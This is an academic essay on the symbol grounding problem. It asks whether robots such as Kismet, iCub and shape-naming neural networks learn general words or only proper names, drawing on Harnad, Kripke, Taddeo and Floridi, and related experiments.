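# Symbol grounding in robots: can training on particular objects teach general words, or only proper names?

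## Proper names, predicates and the symbol grounding problem

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how the symbols inside a system such as a robot or a computer program can have meaning for the system itself, and not only for the people who interpret them. A trainer might teach a robot by holding up a green toy and saying "green" until the robot says "green" whenever the toy is in view. The robot may have learned a word for a colour, which also applies to leaves, frogs and toys it has not seen, or only a label for that one toy, as "Fido" is a label for one dog. The training is compatible with either. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), held that Kismet, a robotic head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, could learn "green" only as a label for the object its trainer had shown it. Judging this claim requires knowing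 what separates a label from a general word, and what would make either one the robot's own rather than its trainer's.

### Harnad's question

The standard statement of the problem comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad criticized the theory that the mind is a symbol system. Such a system consists of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a digital computer. Explicit rules combine and recombine the tokens purely by their shape, and an outside reader can systematically interpret them as being about something. Harnad objected that these symbols, like the words in a printed book, have meaning only because people who already understand them can interpret them. A theory of the mind, he argued, has to explain how those people understand anything.

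Harnad gives the example of someone trying to learn Chinese with only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains a string of characters with other strings, so the learner goes from symbol to symbol without ever finding out what any of them means. An adult who already speaks another language might just manage it. Codebreakers do something similar with dead languages, using their first language and a good deal of knowledge about the world. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for a learner with no language at all, and he puts a purely symbolic program in the same position. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), a study of how the words in dictionaries define one another, concludes more generally that because chains of definitions eventually become circular, at least some words must get their meaning in another way, probably through the senses and movement, before definitions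 can supply the rest.

Harnad drew on John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings by following rules about their shapes, so well that his replies pass for a native speaker's. He understands no Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the same rules understands none either. The inference has many critics. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, points out that what is true of the man in the room need not be true of the whole system, and prefers to read the story as a challenge to explain how a system could understand Chinese when its central symbol manipulator does not. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle was concerned with understanding and directed his argument at neural networks as well as symbolic programs, whereas Harnad addressed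 only symbolic programs and expected his problem to have a solution. Harnad proposed adding networks that learn categories from sensory input.

The robot with the green toy is better off than the dictionary learner, because a camera and some training connect its sound to something that is not a symbol. Harnad warned against making too much of this. Defenders of symbolic theories used to reply that symbols get their meaning from being connected to the world in the right way, and he answered that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. The toy gives one reason to agree with him, since the causal path from the toy through the camera to the sound could be the same whether the sound is a colour word or a pet name.

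### One toy, several meanings

In logic, names and predicates take different kinds of value. In the standard account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* sets out, an interpretation of a language consists of a domain D, which is a non-empty set of things to talk about, and a function I that assigns values to the words. If c is a name, I(c) is one member of D. If Q is a one-place predicate, I(Q) is its extension, the subset of D containing the things Q is true of. A predicate therefore sorts the entire domain, since every member falls either inside the extension or outside it. The sentence "Qc" is true exactly when I(c) belongs to I(Q), so the name supplies a thing that the predicate can be true or false of.

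Let D contain four toys. Toy 1 is a green ball, toy 2 a green brick, toy 3 a red ball and toy 4 a red brick. The trainer has provided one pair, (toy 1, "green"). The robot's sound could be a name, with toy 1 as its value. It could be the predicate English speakers intend, whose extension is {1, 2}. It could also mean "round", with extension {1, 3}, "toy", with extension {1, 2, 3, 4}, or "identical to toy 1", with extension {1}. All five interpretations fit the training, and so do predicates whose extensions are the four remaining subsets of D that include toy 1.

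The one-member predicate expresses what philosophers call a "thisness", which the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haecceity and thisness* (2018) defines as the property of being one specific individual. Hoffmann-Kolss contrasts such properties with qualitative ones, like being red, which do not involve any particular individual. Any name can be turned into a thisness predicate. The logician W. V. Quine proposed replacing "Socrates" with an invented predicate, "Socratizes", true of Socrates alone. Kripke, in *Naming and Necessity* (1980), remarks that the hard question remains, since one must now ask how "Socratizes" gets its extension instead of how "Socrates" gets its reference. Similarly, the robot has to keep track of one individual whether its sound is a name for toy 1 or a predicate true only of toy 1.

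Harnad's use of "name" can mislead here. He means a response that someone gives to a whole class of inputs, as when a child says "horse" to any horse. In this report's terms that is a predicate, or at least the beginnings of one, since Harnad adds that a label alone does not mean "this is a horse" until it can combine with other labels into propositions.

A name in the strict sense keeps referring to the same thing even if the facts about that thing change. Kripke borrows John Stuart Mill's example of Dartmouth, an English town that may have got its name from lying at the mouth of the river Dart. If the river shifted its course, the town would still be Dartmouth, and somebody could deny that Dartmouth lay at the Dart's mouth without contradicting himself. Kripke calls such a name a "rigid designator", an expression that designates the same object in every possible world in which that object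 exists. "Nixon" is rigid, but "the President of the U.S. in 1970" is not, because Humphrey might have won the election, whereas nobody but Nixon might have been Nixon.

Kripke defines rigidity across possible situations, but repainting a robot's training toy changes it over time, so the toy example needs a temporal version of the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators* describes one, on which "Hesperus" designates Venus at every moment, while "the brightest non-lunar object in the evening sky" may designate Venus tonight and a passing comet next year. Rigidity alone also doesn't distinguish proper names from general terms. Many philosophers, following a suggestion of Kripke's, count general terms like "red" as rigid too, because "red" designates the same colour in all possible situations. A proper name differs in that it designates an individual. If the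 trainer paints toy 1 red, its name still designates it, but "green" no longer applies to it.

### Three tests

Three tests follow from these definitions, though they are not an established laboratory protocol. In each test, the trainer must not supply a new label.

In the new-object test, the trainer presents an unfamiliar object that has the property, here the green brick. "Green" applies to the brick, but a name for toy 1 does not. In the changed-object test, the trainer removes the property from the training object, for instance by painting toy 1 red. The name still applies, but "green" no longer does. In the duplicate test, the trainer presents an exact copy of toy 1. "Green" applies to the copy, but the name does not, because the copy is a different toy.

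The table gives the correct answer for each candidate meaning. It also includes a further candidate, "matches the training image", a very narrow predicate that a robot could acquire just by storing what its camera recorded.

| What the sound means | Green brick (new object) | Toy 1 painted red (changed object) | Exact copy of toy 1 (duplicate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for toy 1 | no | yes | no |
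| "Identical to toy 1" | no | yes | no |
| "Green" | yes | no | yes |
| "Round" | no | yes | yes |
| "Toy" | yes | yes | yes |
| "Matches the training image" | no | no | yes |

No single column is enough to show what the robot has learned. A "yes" to the green brick is strong evidence against a name, because a name applies to a second object only if somebody gives it to that object too. (Many people share a name, so a "yes" to a second toy that the trainer has labelled doesn't rule out a name.) But a robot that had learned "toy" would also say "yes", so the trainer also has to try something that lacks the property, such as the red brick. A "no" to the green brick is much weaker evidence than it seems, because it fits a name, "round" and the stored image equally well. A robot that ignores every green thing except the one it trained on may have learned a proper name or a predicate that is far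 too narrow.

The duplicate test distinguishes a predicate from a proper name. However specific a predicate is, if it concerns only the qualities of the toy itself, it must also apply to a perfect copy. The restriction to the toy's own qualities matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* quotes David Lewis's rule that perfect duplicates share their intrinsic properties but, in different surroundings, differ in their extrinsic ones. So the test works for "round" and, on the ordinary view of colour, for "green", but not for "nearest" or "belonging to the trainer", which are also predicates but may not apply to a copy.

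The changed-object test has a different weakness. "Round" and "toy" still apply to a toy after it is repainted, just as its name does, so a "yes" is informative only about the property the experimenter removed. The test also requires a property that the toy can lose and still exist. Kripke thinks some properties are essential to their bearers, and melting a toy down arguably destroys it rather than changes it.

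Recognition errors can make a proper name look like a predicate in both the changed-object and the duplicate test. Kripke distinguishes the properties people use to pick out a thing from the meaning of its name. Someone may first have fixed the reference of "Hesperus" by its place in the sky, but if a comet had knocked Hesperus elsewhere, it would still have been Hesperus. A robot might likewise use greenness to find the toy it has a name for, and fail to recognise the toy once it is painted another colour. If the robot then does not use the name, the name could be mistaken for a colour word. In the duplicate test, the robot might use the name for the copy because it mistakes the copy for the original. People make the same error when they greet a twin by the wrong name, and the word they misuse is still a name. To avoid these errors, experimenters can let the robot watch the toy being painted,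 and show it which toy is the original before putting the two side by side.

These precautions presuppose that the robot can use the word correctly or incorrectly. According to Müller, there is no meaning at all without a standard of right and wrong use. In the toy experiment, the standard is clearly the trainer's. She knows English, so she can tell that calling the red brick "green" is an error, but it is much less clear that this is an error for the robot.

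### The zero semantic commitment condition

Taddeo and Floridi tried to state what a robot would need for the standard to be its own. They say that an internal lookup table pairing every symbol with the right things would somehow ground the symbols, but that the problem is to specify how an artificial agent (a robot or program that senses and acts in an environment) can work out meanings for its symbols by itself and from scratch. Their requirement, the zero semantic commitment condition or Z condition, has three clauses. First, the agent may not have any meanings preinstalled; they call a breach of this clause innatism. Second, nobody who already has meanings may load them in from outside; they call a breach of this clause externalism. Third, the agent may have its own computational, perceptual or procedural capacities, and may use algorithms, sensors and motors to exercise them, provided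 that none of these resources is already semantic.

The boundary between a permitted capacity and a forbidden meaning is blurry. A camera is clearly allowed, but a circuit that responds only to green light could be described as either a perceptual capacity or a built-in category. When Taddeo and Floridi discuss neural networks, they treat built-in feature detectors as forbidden.

Meeting the Z condition is separate from passing the three tests. Suppose an engineer builds a light meter that emits the sound "green" whenever the light from an object falls within a certain band. It gives the right answer for the brick, the painted ball, the copy and any number of new objects, but it fails the Z condition because the engineer chose the band and the word. Now suppose an agent, with no help from anyone, settles on a sound for one particular stone. The sound would fail the new-object test, as a name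 should, but it would violate none of the condition's three clauses. People have many proper names, and nobody regards them as ungrounded for that reason. Answering the complaint that a robot has learned only a name therefore doesn't answer the complaint that its trainer supplied the meaning, because the first is about the range of the word and the second is about where it came from.

Harnad would not separate the two so sharply. He proposes a formal test of whether the system is a symbol system and a behavioural test of whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He holds that if a machine passes both, its meanings are intrinsic to it, although he grants that this would not guarantee subjective meaning. He also allows some feature detectors to be innate. A robot that had the full range of human abilities after years of teaching could therefore satisfy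 Harnad and still violate the Z condition. Taddeo and Floridi adopted his requirement that meaning be intrinsic, but they applied it to how the system acquires meaning, whereas he judged it by what the system can do.

There is reason to doubt that anything could meet their version of the Z condition. Müller argues that an agent needs goals before anything can count as success or failure for it, and that goals have to come from somewhere. Animals have theirs through evolution, which is the kind of innateness the condition rules out. Müller notes that a goal is not yet a meaning, so an agent might start with goals and no semantics. But whenever a system under review has a built-in mark of success, it is judged to fail the condition, and Müller thinks Floridi's own later solution fails for the same reason. If he is right, failing the Z condition does little to distinguish one robot from another,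 though failing the new-object test still does.

Taddeo and Floridi applied the condition to eight strategies and found that none met it. They sorted the strategies into three groups. Representationalist approaches ground symbols in categories that the agent abstracts from its perceptions. Semi-representationalist approaches try to obtain such categories from robots built on simple links between sensing and acting, and non-representationalist approaches try to do without such categories.

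## Kismet and the word "green"

Kismet belongs to the non-representationalist group, whose approach goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks (1990) attacked the assumption that intelligence consists of operating on symbols. A program built on that assumption needs a perception system to describe the world to it. Brooks complained that researchers had by default expected a description in terms of "typed, named individuals and their relationships". In a standard planning puzzle about monkeys and bananas, for example, the program receives facts about boxes, bananas and what is above what, but deciding whether the bananas were rotten would require quite different facts.

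Brooks instead proposed the physical grounding hypothesis, that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and motors. In his experience, builders who accept this soon find they do not need traditional symbolic representations. He wrote that the world is "its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot mainly has to sense it appropriately and often enough.

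His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three layers of control, each connecting sensing to movement. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added up the forces to decide which way to move. A second layer made Allen wander, and a third made it head for distant places. With only the lowest layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then scurry away, without distinguishing one visitor from another.

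Such a robot arguably has no symbol grounding problem, since it has no symbols to ground, but Taddeo and Floridi reply that this only postpones the problem. A robot may get around a room without symbols, but it needs them to develop even a rudimentary language, and somebody then has to explain how they come to mean anything. Kismet is a good test of this reply because its language system was an attempt to add words to a robot of Brooks's kind.

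### How Kismet acquired a word

Paulina Varshavskaya, in *Behavior-Based Early Language Development on a Humanoid Robot* (2002), treated words as tools for influencing other people. She noted that someone who says it has started to rain often wants somebody else to close the window. She drew mainly on the linguist Michael Halliday, who found that infants use their first self-made words for a few practical purposes, such as getting what they need or controlling what others do. She hoped that grounding a robot's words in its intentions would help solve Harnad's problem.

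Kismet was an expressive robot head with four colour cameras, a microphone and a speech synthesizer. Its control system already contained "drives", internal variables such as the level of engagement with the surroundings, and the robot's behaviours served to keep these within bounds. Varshavskaya added a speech drive that making a sound reduced, and an exploration drive that grew when nobody was around and that babbling reduced.

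The system also has "releasers", variables that register particular conditions in the surroundings or inside the robot. Releasers influence a set of vocal behaviours, small processes that run side by side. Some produce grunts and one produces babble. The rest, which Varshavskaya calls "concepts", produce words. Each concept has a label (a string of speech sounds), a number that expresses confidence in the label, and receptors that respond to releasers. Each receptor has a gain, or weight. The most active concept competes with the most active grunt and the babble for the synthesizer. If none is active enough, Kismet stays silent.

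When someone speaks, every concept compares the sounds with its own label. The comparison allows for sounds that the recogniser tends to confuse, favours longer matches and ignores matches of a single sound. If no existing concept responds strongly enough to block it, the program creates a new concept and uses the string it has just heard as the label. The new concept receives one receptor for every kind of releaser in the system, all with the same default gain. At this point its label has no special connection to anything Kismet can sense, and any such connection has to come from changes in the gains. The rule for changing a gain G is

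G(t+1) = G(t) + α · R · G(t) · UG

where R is the receptor's current response, α sets the speed of learning, and UG is a correction that applies to all of the concept's receptors. If the concept was inactive,

UG = C_heard · C / (d + 1)

and if it was active,

UG = −k · C_heard · C · d

C_heard is the confidence that the recogniser heard correctly, C is the concept's confidence in its label, and d is the distance between the label and the heard string, which is 0 for a perfect match. The rule applies to a concept only if C is high and the concept's responses to the releasers and to the speech differ markedly. The gains rise when Kismet hears the label but the concept did not respond, and fall when the concept responds but Kismet hears something else. Varshavskaya made k small because people often talk about things that are out of view, and a robot should not unlearn a word each time this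 happens.

This example of the rule uses invented numbers. Suppose Kismet already has a concept labelled "griyn", with every gain at 1. Let α be 0.5, k be 0.1, C_heard be 0.8 and C be 0.9, and let a receptor's response be 1 or 0. The teacher shows a green toy and says "green", but the concept stays inactive. The match is perfect, so UG is 0.8 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.72. Each responding receptor's gain rises to 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.72 = 1.36. Next the teacher shows a yellow toy and says "yellow", and the "griyn" concept wrongly becomes active. If d is 3, UG is −0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 3 = −0.216, and a responding receptor's gain falls from 1.36 to about 1.21.

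| Receptor responds to | Gain at the start | After the missed "green" | After the error with the yellow toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green things | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| Any bright toy | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.21 |
| A loud noise (absent throughout) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the first correction, the gains do not distinguish green from bright, because the toy set off both receptors and both gains rose by the same amount. Kismet needs the yellow toy to separate the two. It also needs to have a releaser that responds to green toys and not to yellow ones, because the rule can strengthen or weaken the receptors a concept has but cannot create a new kind of releaser.

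### The colour session

Poor speech recognition and Kismet's often unpredictable behaviour had hampered an earlier evaluation. Varshavskaya therefore gave the recogniser a vocabulary of 20 words that people often used with the robot, and added new strings as concepts appeared. She reported two 15-minute teaching sessions.

In the first, the teacher tried to attach words to things Kismet could already do. The behaviour of orienting towards something had several garbled labels before it got one close to "look here", and the seeking behaviour got part of "wanna". In the second, the teacher tried to teach "green" and "yellow" by showing Kismet a toy of the right colour, saying the word while Kismet was attending to the toy, and then taking the toy away. The teacher returned it only if Kismet showed seeking behaviour and made a sound resembling the word. Kismet formed two new concepts, labelled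 "griyn" and "yehlow".

This is a modest result. The program creates a concept for any string not already attached to one, so the appearance of "griyn" shows that the recogniser detected the word but gives little evidence of what the word was connected to. Varshavskaya acknowledges that she had no satisfactory way to show that the labels corresponded to the colour categories. She gives no count of successful requests and reports no trial with a new green object. She calls the results preliminary and the learning methods placeholders for better ones.

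### The "Blackie" objection

Taddeo and Floridi's case against Kismet has four steps.

1. The trainer supplies the link between "green" and the green toy, and Kismet copies it.
2. If someone showed Kismet several green objects of different shapes, including the toy from the training, it would recognise only that toy as green.
3. "Green" is therefore a proper name for the toy, in the way that "Blackie" may be the name of a black dog.
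4. Kismet is limited to such names because it has no representations, and without them it cannot connect a symbol to a category.

The first step concerns where the word's meaning comes from. Taddeo and Floridi consider the training not very different from uploading a lookup table. They also reject the comparison with infants. We may assume that a human learner has an inborn readiness for language and a community that already speaks one, but for an artificial agent these are part of what must be explained. They are right that Kismet fails their Z condition, which forbids built-in and imported meanings, because the teacher chose the words and when to say them, and the designers chose the releasers.

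The comparison to a lookup table is still unfair. Someone who writes a table has to specify what each word goes with, but Kismet's teacher supplied a sound and a toy, and the gain rule determined which of the toy's effects on the releasers mattered. In any case, a borrowed word can be general, so the first step doesn't support the claim that Kismet learned a name.

That claim rests on the second step, a prediction that Taddeo and Floridi state as a fact about Kismet. They cite no trial, and Varshavskaya's paper contains none. Even if the prediction were correct, the third step wouldn't follow, since a very narrow predicate would produce the same result. In the Blackie example, they assume what they have to show. People know that "Blackie" is a name because they use it for one dog and withhold it from other black dogs, including any that look just like him. Nobody has observed Kismet restricting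 a word to one object in this way.

### Could "griyn" be a proper name?

The system's design gives some reason to think that it could not. When a toy is in view, the activation of the "griyn" concept depends on the readings of the releasers, on the gains, and on what Kismet has just heard. If the teacher replaces the toy with an exact copy, in the same light and position, and Kismet's internal state is the same, every releaser has the same reading as before. The concept therefore has the same activation, whatever values the gains have reached. Kismet would use the word for the copy exactly as it used it for the original, which is how a predicate behaves in the duplicate test.

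Taddeo and Floridi could answer that Kismet would be mistaking the copy for the original. But people who call a twin by the wrong name have one particular twin in mind, and they withdraw the name when they find out which twin they have met. Varshavskaya describes nothing that would let Kismet do either. No component records that a returning toy is the same one that went away, so it is hard to see what would make the copy the wrong toy for Kismet.

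The word should therefore spread to anything that affects the releasers in the same way as the toy, so its range depends on what the releasers respond to. Kismet's visual system combined three basic detectors, for faces, for motion and for colours that stand out. If the releasers registered nothing more specific about colour, a yellow duck would affect them much as a green frog does, and "griyn" would apply to any brightly coloured toy. That would be the opposite of the failure Taddeo and Floridi predicted. If one releaser responded specifically to green, "griyn" could have come to apply to green things in general, but the designers would then have built that category in. If a releaser responded to something unusual about the training toy, such as its shape, Kismet might indeed not apply the word to other green objects, but it would apply it to a second toy from the same mould.

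Varshavskaya does not list all the releasers. For details of the implementation, she refers to her MIT master's thesis, *Early pragmatic language development for an infant robot* (2002), which is under the spelling Varchavskaia. It is unclear from her paper whether any releaser responded specifically to green, and so whether "griyn" was too broad, too narrow or about right, but it would not be a proper name in any of these cases.

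The teacher could have narrowed this down with a short test, showing Kismet a green toy of a different shape and a yellow toy of the same shape as the original green one. Varshavskaya's software displayed the current priority of each vocal behaviour on a screen, so she could have watched how the "griyn" concept responded to each toy even if Kismet said nothing.

### Does a set of gains count as a representation?

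Taddeo and Floridi blame Kismet's supposed limitation on a lack of representations, and conclude from their review that even the simplest abstract category is impossible without them. But Varshavskaya writes that the purpose of updating the gains is to arrive at "some consistent representation of releaser properties" for each behaviour, so she does not describe her robot as lacking representations.

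The gains arguably count as a representation, if a representation is an internal state that stands for something and can guide behaviour towards it. They result from Kismet's experience with a word, persist from one showing to the next, and help determine when Kismet says the word. If the "griyn" concept ended up with a high gain for green things and low gains for everything else, we could reasonably say that this pattern stood for green things.

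The colour session also shows a weakness in this claim. A gain only adjusts the influence of what a releaser is currently registering. When the teacher has hidden the green toy, the releasers that responded to its appearance presumably switch off, and a high gain on an inactive releaser has no effect. Yet this is when Kismet is supposed to ask for the green toy and not the yellow one. Each new concept also has receptors for conditions inside the robot, so the seeking behaviour might activate "griyn", but it would seem to activate "yehlow" just as well. Varshavskaya doesn't explain how the system would choose between them. To ask for an absent toy, a robot needs a state that stays active without the toy, and the gains alone don't provide one.

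So Kismet may have representations in an undemanding sense but not in a more demanding one. Neither reading supports the fourth step of the objection. The engineer's light meter has no representations in the demanding sense, and it still sorts new objects correctly. If anything, a lack of representations makes proper names harder to acquire, because using a name requires keeping track of one individual. A robot that reacts only to the features in front of it treats everything with those features alike, as Allen did when it retreated from anyone who came close. Brooks had objected to systems that received a world already divided into named individuals, and a robot in his tradition is unlikely to have proper names.

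Taddeo and Floridi's argument about the source of Kismet's words survives all this.

### One teacher and eight learners

The same argument is their only one against *Experiments in Learning by Imitation*, by Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn (1999). Billard and Dautenhahn had earlier used a human or another robot to teach a physical robot words for its perceptions. To test whether the method worked for a group, they simulated nine mobile robots. One started with a complete vocabulary for coloured patches on the ground and for positions relative to a home point, and the other eight started with no words.

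The teacher and learner followed each other by tracking lights on each other's bodies. As they moved, the teacher sent out radio signals that served as words for what it was sensing, such as the colour of a patch, its distance from home or its direction. The learner associated each signal with its own sensor readings. These were usually similar to the teacher's, because the learner faced the same way and had travelled the same route. Correct associations eventually outweighed wrong ones because they occurred more often. A learner that had met the same pairing often enough became a teacher, but it kept learning and could correct its mistakes.

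The learning was Hebbian, which means the connection between two things grows stronger when they occur together. Billard and Dautenhahn found that robots that could follow one another reached a common understanding of the words faster and more fully than robots that could not. Following was necessary for learning words about the robot's own position.

In a further simulation, all nine robots began with 31 words, for nine colours, 14 distances and eight angles. They used these words to tell one another where the coloured patches were, so that a robot could learn a patch's location without having been there. Proper names for the patches would be poorly suited to this. A distance word has to apply anywhere on a circle around the home point, including places the robot has never visited, and it has to combine with different angle words to pick out different locations. Taddeo and Floridi do not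 accuse these robots of having learned only names, and such a charge would be hard to defend. Yet these robots, like Kismet, acquired their words by linking a teacher's signals to their own sensor readings.

Taddeo and Floridi make three objections. The first is that the learners' associative memory is an unexplained semantic resource, which is a form of innatism. The second is that the learners receive a finished language from outside, which is externalism. The third is that the teacher's knowledge of that language is unexplained, when a solution should account for the origin of such knowledge.

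The objection to the associative memory is the weakest of these. A mechanism that links whatever occurs together has no meanings of its own, and the Z condition explicitly allows an agent to have computational capacities. The objection would be stronger against the sensors if they sorted patches into nine colours before any learning. The objection to the finished language is correct under the Z condition, although the learners receive only signals. Billard and Dautenhahn stress that each learner interprets the signals through its own measurements, and that teacher and learner need not have the same kind of sensors.

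The complaint about the teacher is right that these simulations do not explain where the first vocabulary came from. But that is a question about the history of the language, not about the learner. Children cannot explain the origin of English either, yet their words are meaningful to them. Taddeo and Floridi would say that we may take a child's capacity for meaning for granted. In that case, the disagreement is about what that capacity consists of, and removing the teacher would not resolve it.

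### A robot that learned "no"

Many of the words infants learn first don't name an object or describe a property. "No", "hi" and "bye" are typically among the first ten. Varshavskaya's view of words as tools fits these words better than it fits "green". In *Robots That Say "No"* (2017), Förster, Saunders and Nehaniv tested whether a robot could pick up "no" from ordinary conversation.

They used iCub, a humanoid robot the size of a small child, and ten participants who did not know what the experiment was about. In most earlier work on grounding, the teacher was the system's builder or someone with special training. The participants had to teach the robot the names of five boxes, each printed with a shape such as a heart or a crescent moon, and talk to it as if it were about two years old. Each participant had five sessions of about five minutes.

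The experimenters gave every box a positive, neutral or negative value, which set the robot's "motivational state". The robot smiled and held out its hand when a participant picked up a box with a positive value, and frowned and turned its head away when the value was negative. The values changed from session to session, so the participants could not know in advance which boxes the robot would refuse.

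The robot began with no words. After each session, software picked out the most strongly emphasised word in each of the participant's utterances and stored it with the robot's state at the time, including which box was involved, what the robot was doing and its motivational state. In the next session, the robot found the three stored states nearest to its current one, and spoke a word once it had been the best match often enough.

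The participants put the robot's frowns into words, as parents do with infants, saying "no, you do not like that" or just "no". About one in every six or seven of their utterances contained a negation. In an earlier experiment with the same robot but no such displays, "no" had been only the fiftieth most common word, but here it was the second most common of the emphasised words from which the robot learned. When participants described the robot's apparent dislike in this way, it was in a negative state about two thirds of the time, which was often enough for it to associate the word with the state.

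Observers judged 66.1% of the robot's negative utterances appropriate. As a rough comparison, two of the five boxes had a negative value in any session, so a robot that said "no" to every box would have been right 40% of the time. The 66.1% figure is somewhat uncertain, because a second observer rated about a fifth of the utterances and the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Förster and colleagues also had no data on how often toddlers use "no" appropriately.

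The robot did not process speech during a session, so it could answer a question at the right moment only by luck. Observers often could not tell whether a "no" was a refusal of the box or a denial, such as "no, it is not a heart". The mechanism better supports refusal, which requires only a negative state. A denial also needs a statement to reject, and the robot had not processed any.

None of the three tests with toys applies directly to "no", because the word is not true or false of a box. The changing values do, however, give a partial test of whether the robot uses the word on the right occasions. Each box had a positive value in two of the five sessions, a negative value in two and a neutral value in one. A robot that had attached "no" to one particular box would soon have said it about a box it was reaching for. But all the boxes were familiar, so the experiment does not show what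 the robot would have said about a new one.

In a follow-up, *Robots Learning to Say 'No'*, Förster, Saunders and colleagues (2018) tested the idea that children first learn "no" from being forbidden things. They had participants push the robot's arm back when it reached for certain boxes, which put the robot into a negative state. The timing of the words relative to the other parts of a prohibition made them seriously doubt that Hebbian-type learning is suitable for grounding language. Those doubts also bear on Billard and Dautenhahn's method, which depends on a word and the relevant sensor readings occurring close together.

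By Taddeo and Floridi's standard, the robot's "no", like Kismet's "green", is not its own, because the participants supplied the word and the experimenters decided which boxes the robot would refuse. Their claim about representations is weaker. A system that stores examples and compares new situations with them never builds a model of a category, and Förster and colleagues describe such methods as arguably representation-free. If they are right, a robot without representations used one word across different boxes and sessions, which we would not expect from Taddeo and Floridi's account of Kismet. If the stored examples do count as representations, Kismet's gains have a similar claim to count, and the premise that Kismet has no representations is false. Förster and colleagues are cautious about what their robot had acquired. They note that a learner which only stores examples does not easily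 form concepts, and they suggest that feedback on whether a word had succeeded might help.

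## Neural networks that learn to name shapes

Taddeo and Floridi thought Kismet could not learn general words because it had no representations. They also rejected Harnad's proposal, which relies most heavily on representations. They credited it with setting the standard for later attempts, but objected that the categories behind its words come from outside the machine. They did not accuse it of producing only proper names.

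### Icons, categories and propositions

Harnad starts from two abilities, which he calls discrimination and identification. Someone looking at two horses discriminates by telling them apart and judging how alike they are, and identifies by calling each one a horse rather than a mule or a donkey. People can discriminate between two things without knowing what either is.

Harnad's model has three stages. The system first forms an iconic representation, an internal copy of the pattern that an object casts on its senses, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. To discriminate between two objects, it lays one icon over the other and registers the mismatch. To identify an object, it must give the same response to every member of a category. Icons are not enough for this, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another. The system must filter them down to the features that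 reliably separate members from non-members, which gives what Harnad calls a categorical representation. He thinks we learn most of these from experience, and he suggests that a neural network does the learning. The network receives icons and feedback about their names, and it adjusts the weight of each feature until it sorts the icons correctly.

Harnad thinks a label means nothing until it can combine with others into propositions, so he adds a symbol system to the network. If "horse" and "stripes" are each grounded in icons and learned features, the string "horse & stripes" can define "zebra", and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition. In this hybrid model, the network connects words to things and the symbol system combines the words.

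### Sorting four shapes

Harnad expects this filtering to change how similar things seem. People find it easier to distinguish a green from a blue than two greens that differ physically by the same amount. This is an example of categorical perception, in which differences seem smaller within a category and larger between categories. In *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft*, Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad (2000) looked for the same effect inside small neural networks that learned to name shapes.

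They drew 256 training images of 50 by 50 pixels, each showing a circle, an ellipse, a square or a rectangle. Each shape appeared in 64 images, in eight sizes and eight positions. Each network had a "retina" of 49 input units in a seven-by-seven grid, and each unit responded to a round patch of the image, most strongly to the pixels at its centre. Six more input units stood for words: one for each shape, plus "symmetric" and "asymmetric". All 55 inputs fed into five hidden units, so whatever a network used to tell the shapes apart had to fit into five numbers. The hidden units fed into 55 outputs with the same layout as the inputs.

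Each network first trained without words. It had to respond to a circle of any size, anywhere in the image, by producing the largest circle on its output retina, and likewise for the other shapes. Cangelosi and colleagues call these largest figures prototypes. After each attempt, a standard procedure called backpropagation adjusted the connections to bring the output closer to the right prototype. After 10,000 passes through the images, the networks made another 2,000 passes in which they had to produce the word for the shape as well as the prototype. The researchers trained ten networks, which differed only in their random starting connections.

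All ten networks learned to sort the shapes without confusing them. They also correctly categorised 32 images that were not in the training set, eight of each shape, and did equally well after learning the words. These tests of generalisation were not very demanding, because the new images showed the same four shapes, apparently in the same eight sizes but in other positions.

To look for categorical perception, Cangelosi and colleagues treated the activations of the five hidden units as coordinates, so each image was a point in a five-dimensional space. They then measured how far the images of each shape spread around their centre, and how far apart the centres of different shapes were.

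| Average over the networks | Before training | After sorting | After learning the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within a shape | 0.315 | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| Distance between shapes | 0.15 | 1.14 | 1.16 |

Both changes are in the direction that categorical perception predicts. Almost all of the separation between shapes arose during the sorting stage, before the networks had any words, so the words mainly labelled categories the networks had already formed.

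### Toil and theft

Cangelosi and colleagues call this way of learning "sensorimotor toil", because the learner has to encounter many examples and have its mistakes corrected. The alternative is "symbolic theft", in which the learner gets a new category from a description in words it already understands, as people do from books and lectures. They add that the theft is usually victimless, since the person giving the description keeps the knowledge.

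To simulate theft, the researchers took away the images. A network received two words together and had to reproduce both. It learned to pair "circle" and "square" with "symmetric", and "ellipse" and "rectangle" with "asymmetric". After 1,000 passes, the researchers brought back the images without any words. No network had ever received an image together with the word "symmetric", so they tested whether a picture of a circle would now produce it. They call success grounding transfer, because the new word becomes connected to images through words that already have a connection.

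Transfer is possible because images and words pass through the same five hidden units. If the word "circle" and a picture of a circle produce similar patterns there, a network that learns to respond to the word with "symmetric" will tend to respond to the picture the same way. As a control, the researchers trained ten networks without teaching them the shape words from images. A network passed if it gave the right word for at least half the images of every shape.

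| Response to images alone | Networks that had learned the shape words | Control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shape word | 97% | 15% |
| Correct choice of "symmetric" or "asymmetric" | 92% | 63% |
| Networks that passed on "symmetric" and "asymmetric" | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

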